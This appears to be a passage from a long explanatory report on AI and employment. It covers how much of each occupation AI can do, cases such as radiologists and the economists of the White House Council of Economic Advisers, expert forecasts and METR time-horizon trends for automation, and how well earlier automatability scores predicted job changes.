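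The tenfold figure follows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that the slowest part of a process limits its speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, a person would need a tenth of the time for each case and could handle ten times as many. Whether everyone keeps a job then depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI costs almost nothing and the price falls to a tenth. Economists measure customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. If the elasticity stays at 1 in size as the price falls, customers buy ten times as much and the firm needs the same number of workers. At 0.5, the firm needs 32% as many, and at 1.5 it needs more than three times as many.

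In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans takes up Amodei's remark and asks when the remaining work becomes a better job and when the job just shrinks. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might think more about strategy, and the better service might attract new clients. Or there might be less legal work to do. Gans suggests that people who see an exposure score ask which tasks AI can do, what expertise the rest requires, whether workers can use the freed time to do the rest better, whether firms will redesign the job, how far demand will grow, and what is missing from the data.

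The remaining share can also disappear. In the O-ring model, the last task is valuable until a machine can do it well, and the model gives no reason to think that the task is beyond machines. Imas adds that firms try hardest to automate a task when it is the only one left. Suppose 500 workers each cost $80,000 a year and automating a task costs $10 million. Automating one of 20 equal tasks saves at most $2 million a year, so it takes at least five years to pay for itself. If the last task has expanded to fill everyone's day, automating it saves $40 million a year and pays for itself in three months.

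For the same reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A consultant has at least seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, while a long-haul driver's job is mostly driving. A commenter on the post pointed out that the change could be very abrupt for people in jobs with many tasks, whose value would keep rising until it suddenly stopped rising.

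Amodei has described both outcomes. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January that AI functions as a "general labor substitute for humans", and he returned to stronger warnings in June. A general substitute would learn the last 10% too. The January statement is compatible with the expansion he described in May if that expansion ends once AI can do the rest. In May he also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so demand and workers may not have time to adjust.

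### Expert tasks and simple tasks

Autor and Thompson argue that the number of people who can do the remaining work depends on whether AI has automated the expert tasks or the simple ones. They first compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers, who both prevent traffic collisions. Median earnings are $36,370 for the guards and $137,380 for the controllers, because few people have the controllers' training.

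Autor and Thompson measure expertise across occupations by the wording of task descriptions. Specialists tend to have their own words for things that most people rarely discuss, so a description full of uncommon words suggests an expert task. "Makes beds" scores very low. The measure is crude, but in 2018 it accounted for about half of the variation in wages among 303 US occupations.

The table gives the figures from 1980 to 2018 for taxi drivers, who lost expert tasks, and proofreaders, who lost simple ones.

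| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Other occupations | +49% | +20% |

With satellite navigation, drivers no longer had to know a city's streets, and spelling checkers automated the simplest part of proofreading. But other things changed too. Ride-hailing apps, for example, brought many people into driving, so the figures do not isolate the effect of losing an expert task.

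If AI filled in the forms and left tax preparers with planning and unusual cases, fewer people would be qualified for the job. Many more could do it if AI supplied the knowledge of tax law and left preparers to deal with clients, as in the IRS's example of associates who follow a software interview. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation raises experts' wages until machines can replace their expertise, and wages then fall as less skilled workers enter the occupation. The model assumes that demand for each occupation's work responds strongly to its price, so employment could be lower than predicted in occupations where demand responds weakly.

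### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review reports a persistent shortage of radiologists in the United States, and some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. These products can spot possible tumors, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. A radiologist also compares the findings with the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, discusses them with other doctors and signs the report.

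Hinton's forecast may have been partly wrong about the technology, although Chicago Booth Review concludes that he was wrong only about the job. Five hundred cleared products show that AI can help with many separate readings, but not that any one system can read whatever scan comes in as well as a radiologist does. Some of the work that radiologists kept may therefore have been reading that AI could not yet do. Demand also grew because the population aged, which would have happened without AI. Radiology therefore shows that a forecast about a whole job can fail badly when it is based on one task, but not how much of this failure was due to the work besides reading scans.

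Hinton partly accepts the distinction. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

Gans uses radiology to show how a hospital might reorganize a job once AI reads images. The hospital could combine consulting with other doctors and supervising the AI models in one broad role, or give each duty to a different specialist. A study that counted only people with the old job title could misjudge what had happened to radiologists.

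### Junior economists

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama, launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis, in October 2026. He built it in his spare time, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) quotes him as saying that, given a choice between today's AI and 20 CEA staff members who have or will earn PhDs, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". People would still have to attend meetings and talk to the press and Congress, but he called this "a fraction of what we did".

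Many of Furman's former colleagues objected. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects some of their responses. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, said officials want to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and his trip to Iowa that day. He thought AI was bad at "reading-the-room" and probably always would be. Casey Mulligan, who served in the CEA during President Trump's first term, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices then needed more economists, because faster research increased the demand for it. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked for Furman, listed the senior posts that his staff went on to hold and wrote that "no model does that".

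According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), Sahm argued in a Bloomberg column that the CEA's most important work is to stop bad ideas, which AI models tend not to do. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo, as a CEA staff member in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Staff economists on leave from universities find it easier to say no than political appointees do, and Sahm found that newcomers were often the best at noticing when something was wrong.

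She also described a project that began when the president asked why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The economists had no good answer and wrote several memos trying to find one. She wrote that AI would have sped up the data work but could not have produced a better answer, because nobody had one. That reasoning is doubtful now that AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before. A more cautious version of her argument is that economists cannot check an explanation of household finances the way mathematicians can check a proof, so it is harder to tell whether a model has found a good one.

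Some of these objections are compatible with Furman's claim about what AI can do. Sahm's point about careers is a reason to keep junior staff even if AI could do all their work, and Mulligan's point is about how much work there will be. But Bernstein's remark about reading the room and Sahm's story about the canal concern AI's ability, because they imply that the written analysis would be worse without people who know the White House and are willing to object.

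Furman (2026) said on November 1, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, that he regretted choosing such a provocative example, but he kept most of the claim. He now estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the CEA's staff of 35 did when he ran it, a larger cut than the 20 he had mentioned in October. He treated what the CEA should do in the future, and whether AI should replace people there, as separate questions.

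Furman also applied the argument to his own jobs. As a junior staff member under President Clinton, he analyzed data, wrote memos and helped with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job under the direction of senior economists. The other 5% was helping the chair on trips, including finding him a new tie after a spill. As chair, Furman spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He also expects AI to affect staff at the Council of Economic Advisers more than junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, although the two offices hire similar people.

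The part of a job left after automation does not always expand. The last 5% of Furman's first job was a tie errand that anyone could easily do, and the chair needed only a limited number of ties. In the O-ring model, the remaining work gains value because the whole result depends on it. When the remaining work is an errand, the firm can give it to somebody else and eliminate the job.

Furman bases his 95% estimate on his knowledge of the work and his experience with AI, not on a test of AI in the White House. No model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's trials on its own research, which suggests that the estimate might be too high for AI working alone. But Furman assumes that experienced economists would direct the work and question the results. His estimate is therefore about how few people the CEA would need, and he says it is "not complete automation".

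### OpenAI's further questions

OpenAI has tried to include some of these considerations in a measure covering the whole US economy. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) considers how much of an occupation's work AI can do, but also whether lower costs would raise demand enough to keep people employed, whether a person is still central to the remaining tasks, and whether people already use AI for the work.

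A person may be central to a job because it requires a license holder or somebody who can take responsibility, because it depends on trust, care or teaching, or because it depends on physical action. Court reporters, for example, have some of the highest exposure scores, but in most US jurisdictions a person must certify each transcript. Richmond applied the questions to 921 occupations and sorted them into four groups. The examples in the table come from a shorter account, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

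| Group | Share of jobs | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, and neither demand nor the need for a person offers much protection | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Will reorganize | 24% | AI can do much of the work and people remain necessary, but demand grows too little to keep all of them | Lawyers, accountants |
| Grow with AI | 12% | AI can do much of the work, and lower costs bring in many more customers | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
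| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in the near term, often because the work is physical | Electricians, roofers |

Tax preparers probably belong in the second group. AI can affect nearly all their tasks, a person has to sign the returns of paying clients, and few people would file more returns if preparation became cheaper.

These questions improve on exposure scores by separating jobs that the scores treat alike. The answers are less reliable, because an OpenAI model supplied the ratings of human necessity and demand. For demand, the model estimated how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Richmond considers these estimates largely consistent with published ones, but the model's elasticities for teachers were between −0.3 and −0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found −0.72, about twice as large. The groups are also hard to apply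 consistently. The shorter account lists software developers among the jobs that will reorganize because demand grows too little, whereas Richmond names them among the occupations where demand responds most to price.

Richmond tested the groups against records of ChatGPT use at work. The records show AI use for tasks that take up 23.8% of working time in the jobs at higher risk and 6.4% in those with less immediate change. But the figure for jobs that should grow is 22.7%, almost the same as for the jobs at risk. The records therefore show where people use AI, which exposure scores already predict to some extent, but do little to confirm which jobs will shrink and which will grow.

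Richmond warns that the groups are not forecasts of job losses and that the method simplifies how an occupation's tasks fit together. The method does not identify the bottlenecks that matter most in the O-ring model. The need for a person may also change as robots improve or people's preferences shift.

### Whether the rest of the job can be learned

People who expect AI to do whole jobs can accept most of this but reply that the rest of the job also consists of tasks. Coordinating a project means finding out who is waiting for what, reminding people and settling conflicts between deadlines. Understanding the context means knowing what the client said last year and which rules the firm cares about. A system could learn some of this from messages, files and recordings of meetings, and it could ask about the rest. Richmond gives the example of software developers, whose work training users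 and meeting with management once looked like the two least exposed parts of the job, and AI can now do both in some formats.

Responsibility is more complicated because it includes both conduct and liability. A responsible tax preparer checks her work, admits mistakes and corrects them, which a system might learn to do. She also answers to the IRS and may have to pay a penalty, which software cannot do. But a company can be liable for its products and buy insurance against their mistakes, so the law does not have to make a person responsible for every case. Lawmakers may still want to, particularly where a mistake could send someone to prison. That would be a decision about who may do the job, and training the system further would not change it.

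Firms have a reason to automate the last human tasks because those tasks are valuable. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, when the economy cannot easily substitute one task's output for another's, firms direct more of their machines to the tasks with the least data, because those tasks limit total output. This leads to complete automation in the model, whereas the O-ring model leaves open whether machines ever reach the last human tasks.

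Firms can also remove tasks instead of automating them. Imas describes "dark warehouses" abroad that firms designed for machines from the start and that run around the clock with few workers. A robot that could not find its way around the people in an ordinary warehouse may do well in a building without any. An accounting firm holds meetings and writes handover notes partly because several people share each client. If one system handled the whole case, much of that coordination would be unnecessary. Testing AI on every task in the old job would therefore include some tasks that the new arrangement did not need.

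This reply is weaker for work such as Sahm's, where the purpose is to tell powerful people that they are wrong. Redesigning a warehouse does not remove the need for that work, and records of it are scarce because good advice often leaves no trace except a plan that nobody carried out. Whether current models can do it is an open question. Researchers could test them with a series of invented proposals, some of them terrible, in briefings that imply the president has already made up his mind, and count how often the models object to the right ones.

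## How long it takes for a learnable job to be learned

Many people agree that machines could in principle learn every job but disagree about when that will happen. One person may expect a system that can replace tax preparers by 2029, and another not before 2090. The two main ways to estimate such a date are asking people who know the field and extending a measured trend.

### Two questions for AI researchers

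The best-known surveys are of researchers who publish at major AI conferences. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. Some predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others predicted "full automation of labor", the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers".

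Both questions tell respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation counts as automatable if somebody could build a machine to do it, even if nobody has. The surveys therefore ask about trainable ability, but they also require the machine to be cheaper than a person.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 10% and 50% in each survey.

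| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

### Why the answers are decades apart

In the 2023 survey, the 50% dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, or nearly every one. The gap was even larger in the two earlier surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities.

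Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This difference would explain the gap only if respondents thought such a disruption was very likely. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may predict adoption even though they were told not to.

The order of the questions seems a better explanation. People asked about full automation of labor first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, so they had a hard case in mind. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured more typical work. If so, the later date reflects more thought about difficult cases, although it may still be less accurate. Researchers could test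 this by asking some respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before predicting a date for all tasks.

Averaging may also exaggerate the gap. Suppose 45% of respondents are sure the milestone will come in 2040, and 55% are sure it will come in 2200. The averaged forecast reaches 50% in 2200. If six in every 100 respondents switch from the later date to the earlier one, the forecast reaches 50% in 2040. Real answers are more spread out, but when many people give very late dates, a small change in opinion can still move the 50% date by decades. The 10% dates in the 2023 survey are only ten years apart.

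The forecast also depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for the years, while the other half were given years and asked for the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% date 17 years away, and the second group's implied one 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The resulting date of 2047 combines two dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

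### Truck drivers, salespeople and the last occupation

Forecasts for single occupations are easier to check. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses, from 17% of the researchers it contacted. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become fully automatable in ten years (2032). For the last occupation to become automatable, the median was about 80 years (roughly 2102). When asked for probabilities by a fixed year, respondents gave truck drivers a 90% chance within 50 years, retail salespeople 80% and surgeons about half, as charted in HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023). The question was how likely the whole occupation was to become automatable, although HolonIQ's caption suggests that half of all surgery may be automated.

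None of these dates has arrived, but some from the 2016 survey have. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 352 respondents expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027 and working in retail by 2031. The first two forecasts seem to have come true, at least by the survey's modest standards. The translation milestone requires only the quality expected of a fluent speaker with no training as a translator. The 2016 respondents put truck driving 11 years away, which would be next year, but the 2022 respondents still put it ten years away.

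Forecasts for mathematics were wrong in the other direction. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 17 years to wire a new house, 22 to prove theorems fit for top journals, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The 2023 question was stricter because it allowed no further human input, but the researchers still seem to have been wrong to expect house wiring first, since there is no comparable news of robots doing it.

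The answers about the last occupation to be automated may contain the same mistake. In 2023, the largest group of suggestions was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. The respondents know how hard their own work is for people, but computers can check the results of programming and mathematics, and AI has since advanced fastest in these fields.

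*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), an older survey, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about shares of tasks instead of occupations. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts also gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Individual answers for the ten-year share ranged from 10% to 100%.

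The 40% forecast was for 2023, but nobody can say whether it was right. Epoch AI points out that the survey didn't define "automatable" or specify what the percentages were percentages of. A respondent could have counted tasks, hours or wages. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's recent estimate of 40.2% is the share of working time spent on tasks that AI could do in half the time, usually with a person still involved, so its closeness to 40% doesn't confirm the forecast.

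### A panel's date for desk work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel's members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains, this requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

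- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

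Reports of the 2050 date often leave out the assumption behind it. Multiplying the expert medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

The panel's milestone is easier than high-level machine intelligence because it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person, but harder because the machine has to beat a very good professional. The panel's date is slightly later than the 2047 in the 2023 survey, even though excluding physical work might be expected to make it much earlier. The panel's experts come from a wider range of fields than the conference authors, which could partly explain the later date. The milestone also depends on the panel's opinion. If a system met both conditions but most members disagreed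 that it had, the milestone would officially not have been reached.

The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. On April 20, the best model's figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a new measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model came to 3.1 hours. Most of the progress the panel expected in eight months had taken less than three weeks. This is a reason to suspect that the panel underestimates the pace in software, though it does not show that 2050 is too late for all desk work.

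### Extending the time horizon

The measurement came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time an expert needs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has three steps:

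1. People with relevant experience attempt a set of software and research tasks while the researchers time them. In the original set, the tasks took people between one second and 16 hours.
2. Each AI model attempts every task about eight times.
3. The researchers fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

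P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is only one hour, so an employer who needs reliable work should look at that figure instead.

In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the test contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish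 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes between five and six doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach one year in the summer of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, they would reach it in early 2030.

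Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people hardly affect these dates. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about those times. The errors could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at the current rate moves the date by about four months. Errors could matter more if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The measured times would then understate how long those tasks are, which could distort the doubling time itself.

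A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. This mildly supports applying METR's assumption to longer tasks, but it does not show that the pattern continues to year-long tasks, which nobody has timed.

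The most serious doubt is whether the trend applies to other kinds of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses software tasks, many with results that a program can check. The November update also tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend measured on checkable software may therefore correctly predict when AI will be able to do programmers' coding but not when it will be able to give a tax preparer's advice.

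### If AI speeds up its own development

Trends can also accelerate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) examined how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. Newsroom America describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Outsiders can't check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

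Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, ten doublings take three years. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten take about 16 months, and an unlimited number fit into 18 months. Nothing real can double without limit, so something must eventually slow the process, and the dispute is about how soon.

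In METR's tests of judgment, models were bad at designing useful evaluations, which is part of AI research. If research depends on such work, how fast people can do it will limit the pace of research even when coding takes no time, as the O-ring model predicts. If models learn this judgment too, the limit may become the supply of computer chips. The expert panel gave its forecasts about six months before METR's assessment came out, so the 2050 forecast does not take it into account.

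### Freelance work has no time horizon

A time horizon exists only if longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, when the best automation rate had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. It grouped projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In METR's formula, a flat success rate means that b is zero and the model's chance of success is the same at every length. There is then no particular length at which the model succeeds half the time, so it has no time horizon.

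The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the variety of the work. Models could not playtest a game in real time, which may not take a person long, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

Length might still matter within each kind of work. Suppose a model completes 30% of short coding projects, 20% of long ones and no music projects. If half the short projects and four-fifths of the long ones are coding, and the rest are music, the overall rates are 15% for short projects and 16% for long ones. The overall rate barely changes with length, even though longer coding projects are harder. METR's trend could therefore be right about software without showing when AI could do a mixed set of jobs. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving cars and computer use, but many of its data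 were less reliable than those for software.

### Computing power as a clock

Epoch AI's GATE model extrapolates from computing power instead. It represents the whole economy as a loop. Investment buys more computing power, which produces AI systems that automate more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. GATE measures "effective" computing power, which counts a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips.

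In Epoch AI's model, extra computing power automates no additional tasks until it passes a threshold. Above that threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until the share reaches 100%. With the default settings, AI systems can do 20% of tasks at about 10³⁰·⁶ training operations and all of them at 10³⁶·⁵. Each tenfold increase between these points adds about 13 percentage points.

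The key assumption is that the line reaches 100% at all. By default, investors in the model are certain that AI will eventually automate every task. Users can make investors doubtful or set a lower maximum, but then the users are deciding how much work is learnable. GATE can show what follows if computing power is enough to learn every job, but it can't provide evidence for that assumption.

The date depends heavily on where the line ends. Epoch AI takes 10³⁶·⁵ from a 2020 report in which Cotra estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and it considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ plausible. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If training grew by a factor of 100,000 per decade, which Epoch AI gives as the current trend, it would reach the three values at these dates:

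| Training needed to automate all tasks | Date at a steady rate of growth |
|---|---|
| 10³³ operations | 2039 |
| 10³⁶·⁵ operations | 2046 |
| 10⁴¹ operations | 2055 |

The calculation leaves out the investment loop and the benefit of running models for longer, both of which would make the dates earlier. It is useful only for showing that one uncertain number can change the answer by 16 years.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as "conditional forecasts", not its own predictions, and considers the model more useful for general patterns than for exact figures. The model does not specify which tasks are hard, so it gives no date for tax preparers. It also assumes that progress comes only from computing power and better algorithms, which leaves out two major obstacles to training, a lack of records and no way to check the result.

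### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Most of these dates are hard to prove wrong. The table compares what four of the forecasts specify.

| Forecast | Standard | What decides the result | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, all tasks | Better and cheaper than workers | Nothing named | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, all occupations | Better and cheaper than workers | Nothing named | 2116 |
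| Forecasting Research Institute, desk work | Beats the 90th percentile at up to five times the cost | A majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour software tasks | 80% success | METR's test | 2030 |

Superforecasters expected models to reach an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, while the public expected 2037. METR's measurements could soon show which group was closer, but they cover only software tasks, and no job is made up of the tasks in METR's test.

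*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecast for one occupation, software engineers at the leading AI company. The milestone is reached when the company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This standard is clear, but no company actually faces the choice, so someone would have to guess what the company would do. A company might also choose the AI because it does an enormous amount of routine coding, even if it could not do everything the engineers do.

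A better forecast would name an occupation, a date, a standard and a test. The earlier example, that a system will prepare 99 in 100 returns without error by April 2028, lacks only the test, which could be a new set of TaxLab cases. The forecasters would also have to agree in advance on who may choose the tools and how much each attempt may cost, since otherwise someone could blame a failure on the setup.

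Suppose an enthusiast gives this a 70% chance and a skeptic gives it 5%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If a system succeeds, the enthusiast scores 0.09 and the skeptic 0.90. If none does, they score 0.49 and 0.0025. One result could be luck, but the same exercise for 50 occupations would show fairly well whose picture of AI was more accurate. It would work only if the two disagreed about the next few years, because a disagreement only about 2070 can't be scored until then.

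TaxLab covers only part of the tax preparer's job, so the skeptic could lose and still reasonably doubt that a system can do the rest. To test tax advice, people would first have to collect real examples, wait to see how they turned out, and agree on what a competent preparer should have recommended.

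## Whether automatability scores have predicted what happened to jobs

Some automatability scores are now old enough to compare with what happened. In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated telemarketers and insurance underwriters among the most automatable occupations in the United States. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% between 2008 and 2018, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the number of underwriters grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, according to the think tank ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022). The number of recreational therapists, rated among the least automatable, fell by 8.9%.

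### What a fair test would be

Frey and Osborne scored whether jobs could technically be automated, but ITIF's title treats their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. Coelli and Borland (2019) point out in *Behind the headline number* that Frey and Osborne wrote, "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Frey and Osborne were partly to blame for the confusion, because they also wrote that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

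If a score concerns only what machines could do, a job that survives does not refute it. Suppose machines could do a share s of an occupation's work, firms give machines a share u of that part, and the amount of work customers want changes by a factor g. If the remaining work takes people as long as before, employment changes by a factor of

(1 − su) × g.

Suppose machines could do 60% of tax preparers' work, firms use them for a fifth of that 60%, and customers want 15% more work done. Employment would then be (1 − 0.6 × 0.2) × 1.15 ≈ 1.01 times what it was, a rise of 1%, even though the score of 60% was right. If firms used machines for all of that 60%, employment would fall by 54% with the same rise in demand.

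Still, a score is useful only if some outcome could show it to be wrong. If it measures something real and technology matters much for employment, high-scoring occupations should at least do worse than low-scoring ones. The score should also be more accurate than simpler predictions available at the time. Coelli and Borland apply both tests. Another approach is to measure automation itself, which is closer than employment to what the scores describe.

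### Employment after the scores

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation with employment growth in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, they found a relationship that is unlikely to be due to chance. On average, an occupation with a probability of zero grew by about 13%, and one with a probability of 100% by about 6%. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

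They then added a 2003 classification that divides work into four categories, according to whether it is routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual. These categories alone accounted for 8.2% of the variation, and adding Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores raised this only to 8.4%. Employment in routine cognitive work, such as office administration and sales, grew by about 1%, while employment in the other three categories grew by 11% or 12%. The scores predicted some of the variation on their own mainly because they overlapped with these categories. Frey and Osborne had put 81% of routine cognitive employment at high risk, but only 12% of non-routine cognitive employment.

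Five years is a short time to test scores that were supposed to apply to "perhaps a decade or two", but Coelli and Borland found much the same over 2010 to 2018. In ITIF's comparison, which runs to the end of 2021, higher-scoring occupations did somewhat worse. The correlation was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation.

The OECD's own scores, which come from a 2012 survey of workers and put 14% of jobs at high risk, did better. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares them with employment in 38 broad occupations across 21 countries and concludes that they were "good predictors" of employment growth. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of these occupations and by 18% in the safer half. The few occupations that shrank, such as clerical support workers and printers, mostly had above-average risk.

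That conclusion is somewhat generous to the scores. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Anything that favored educated workers over those seven years would therefore have produced a similar gap, even without automation. Unlike Coelli and Borland, the OECD brief does not compare the scores with a simpler predictor. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, at 50%, and the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth either.

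### Occupations that writers used as examples
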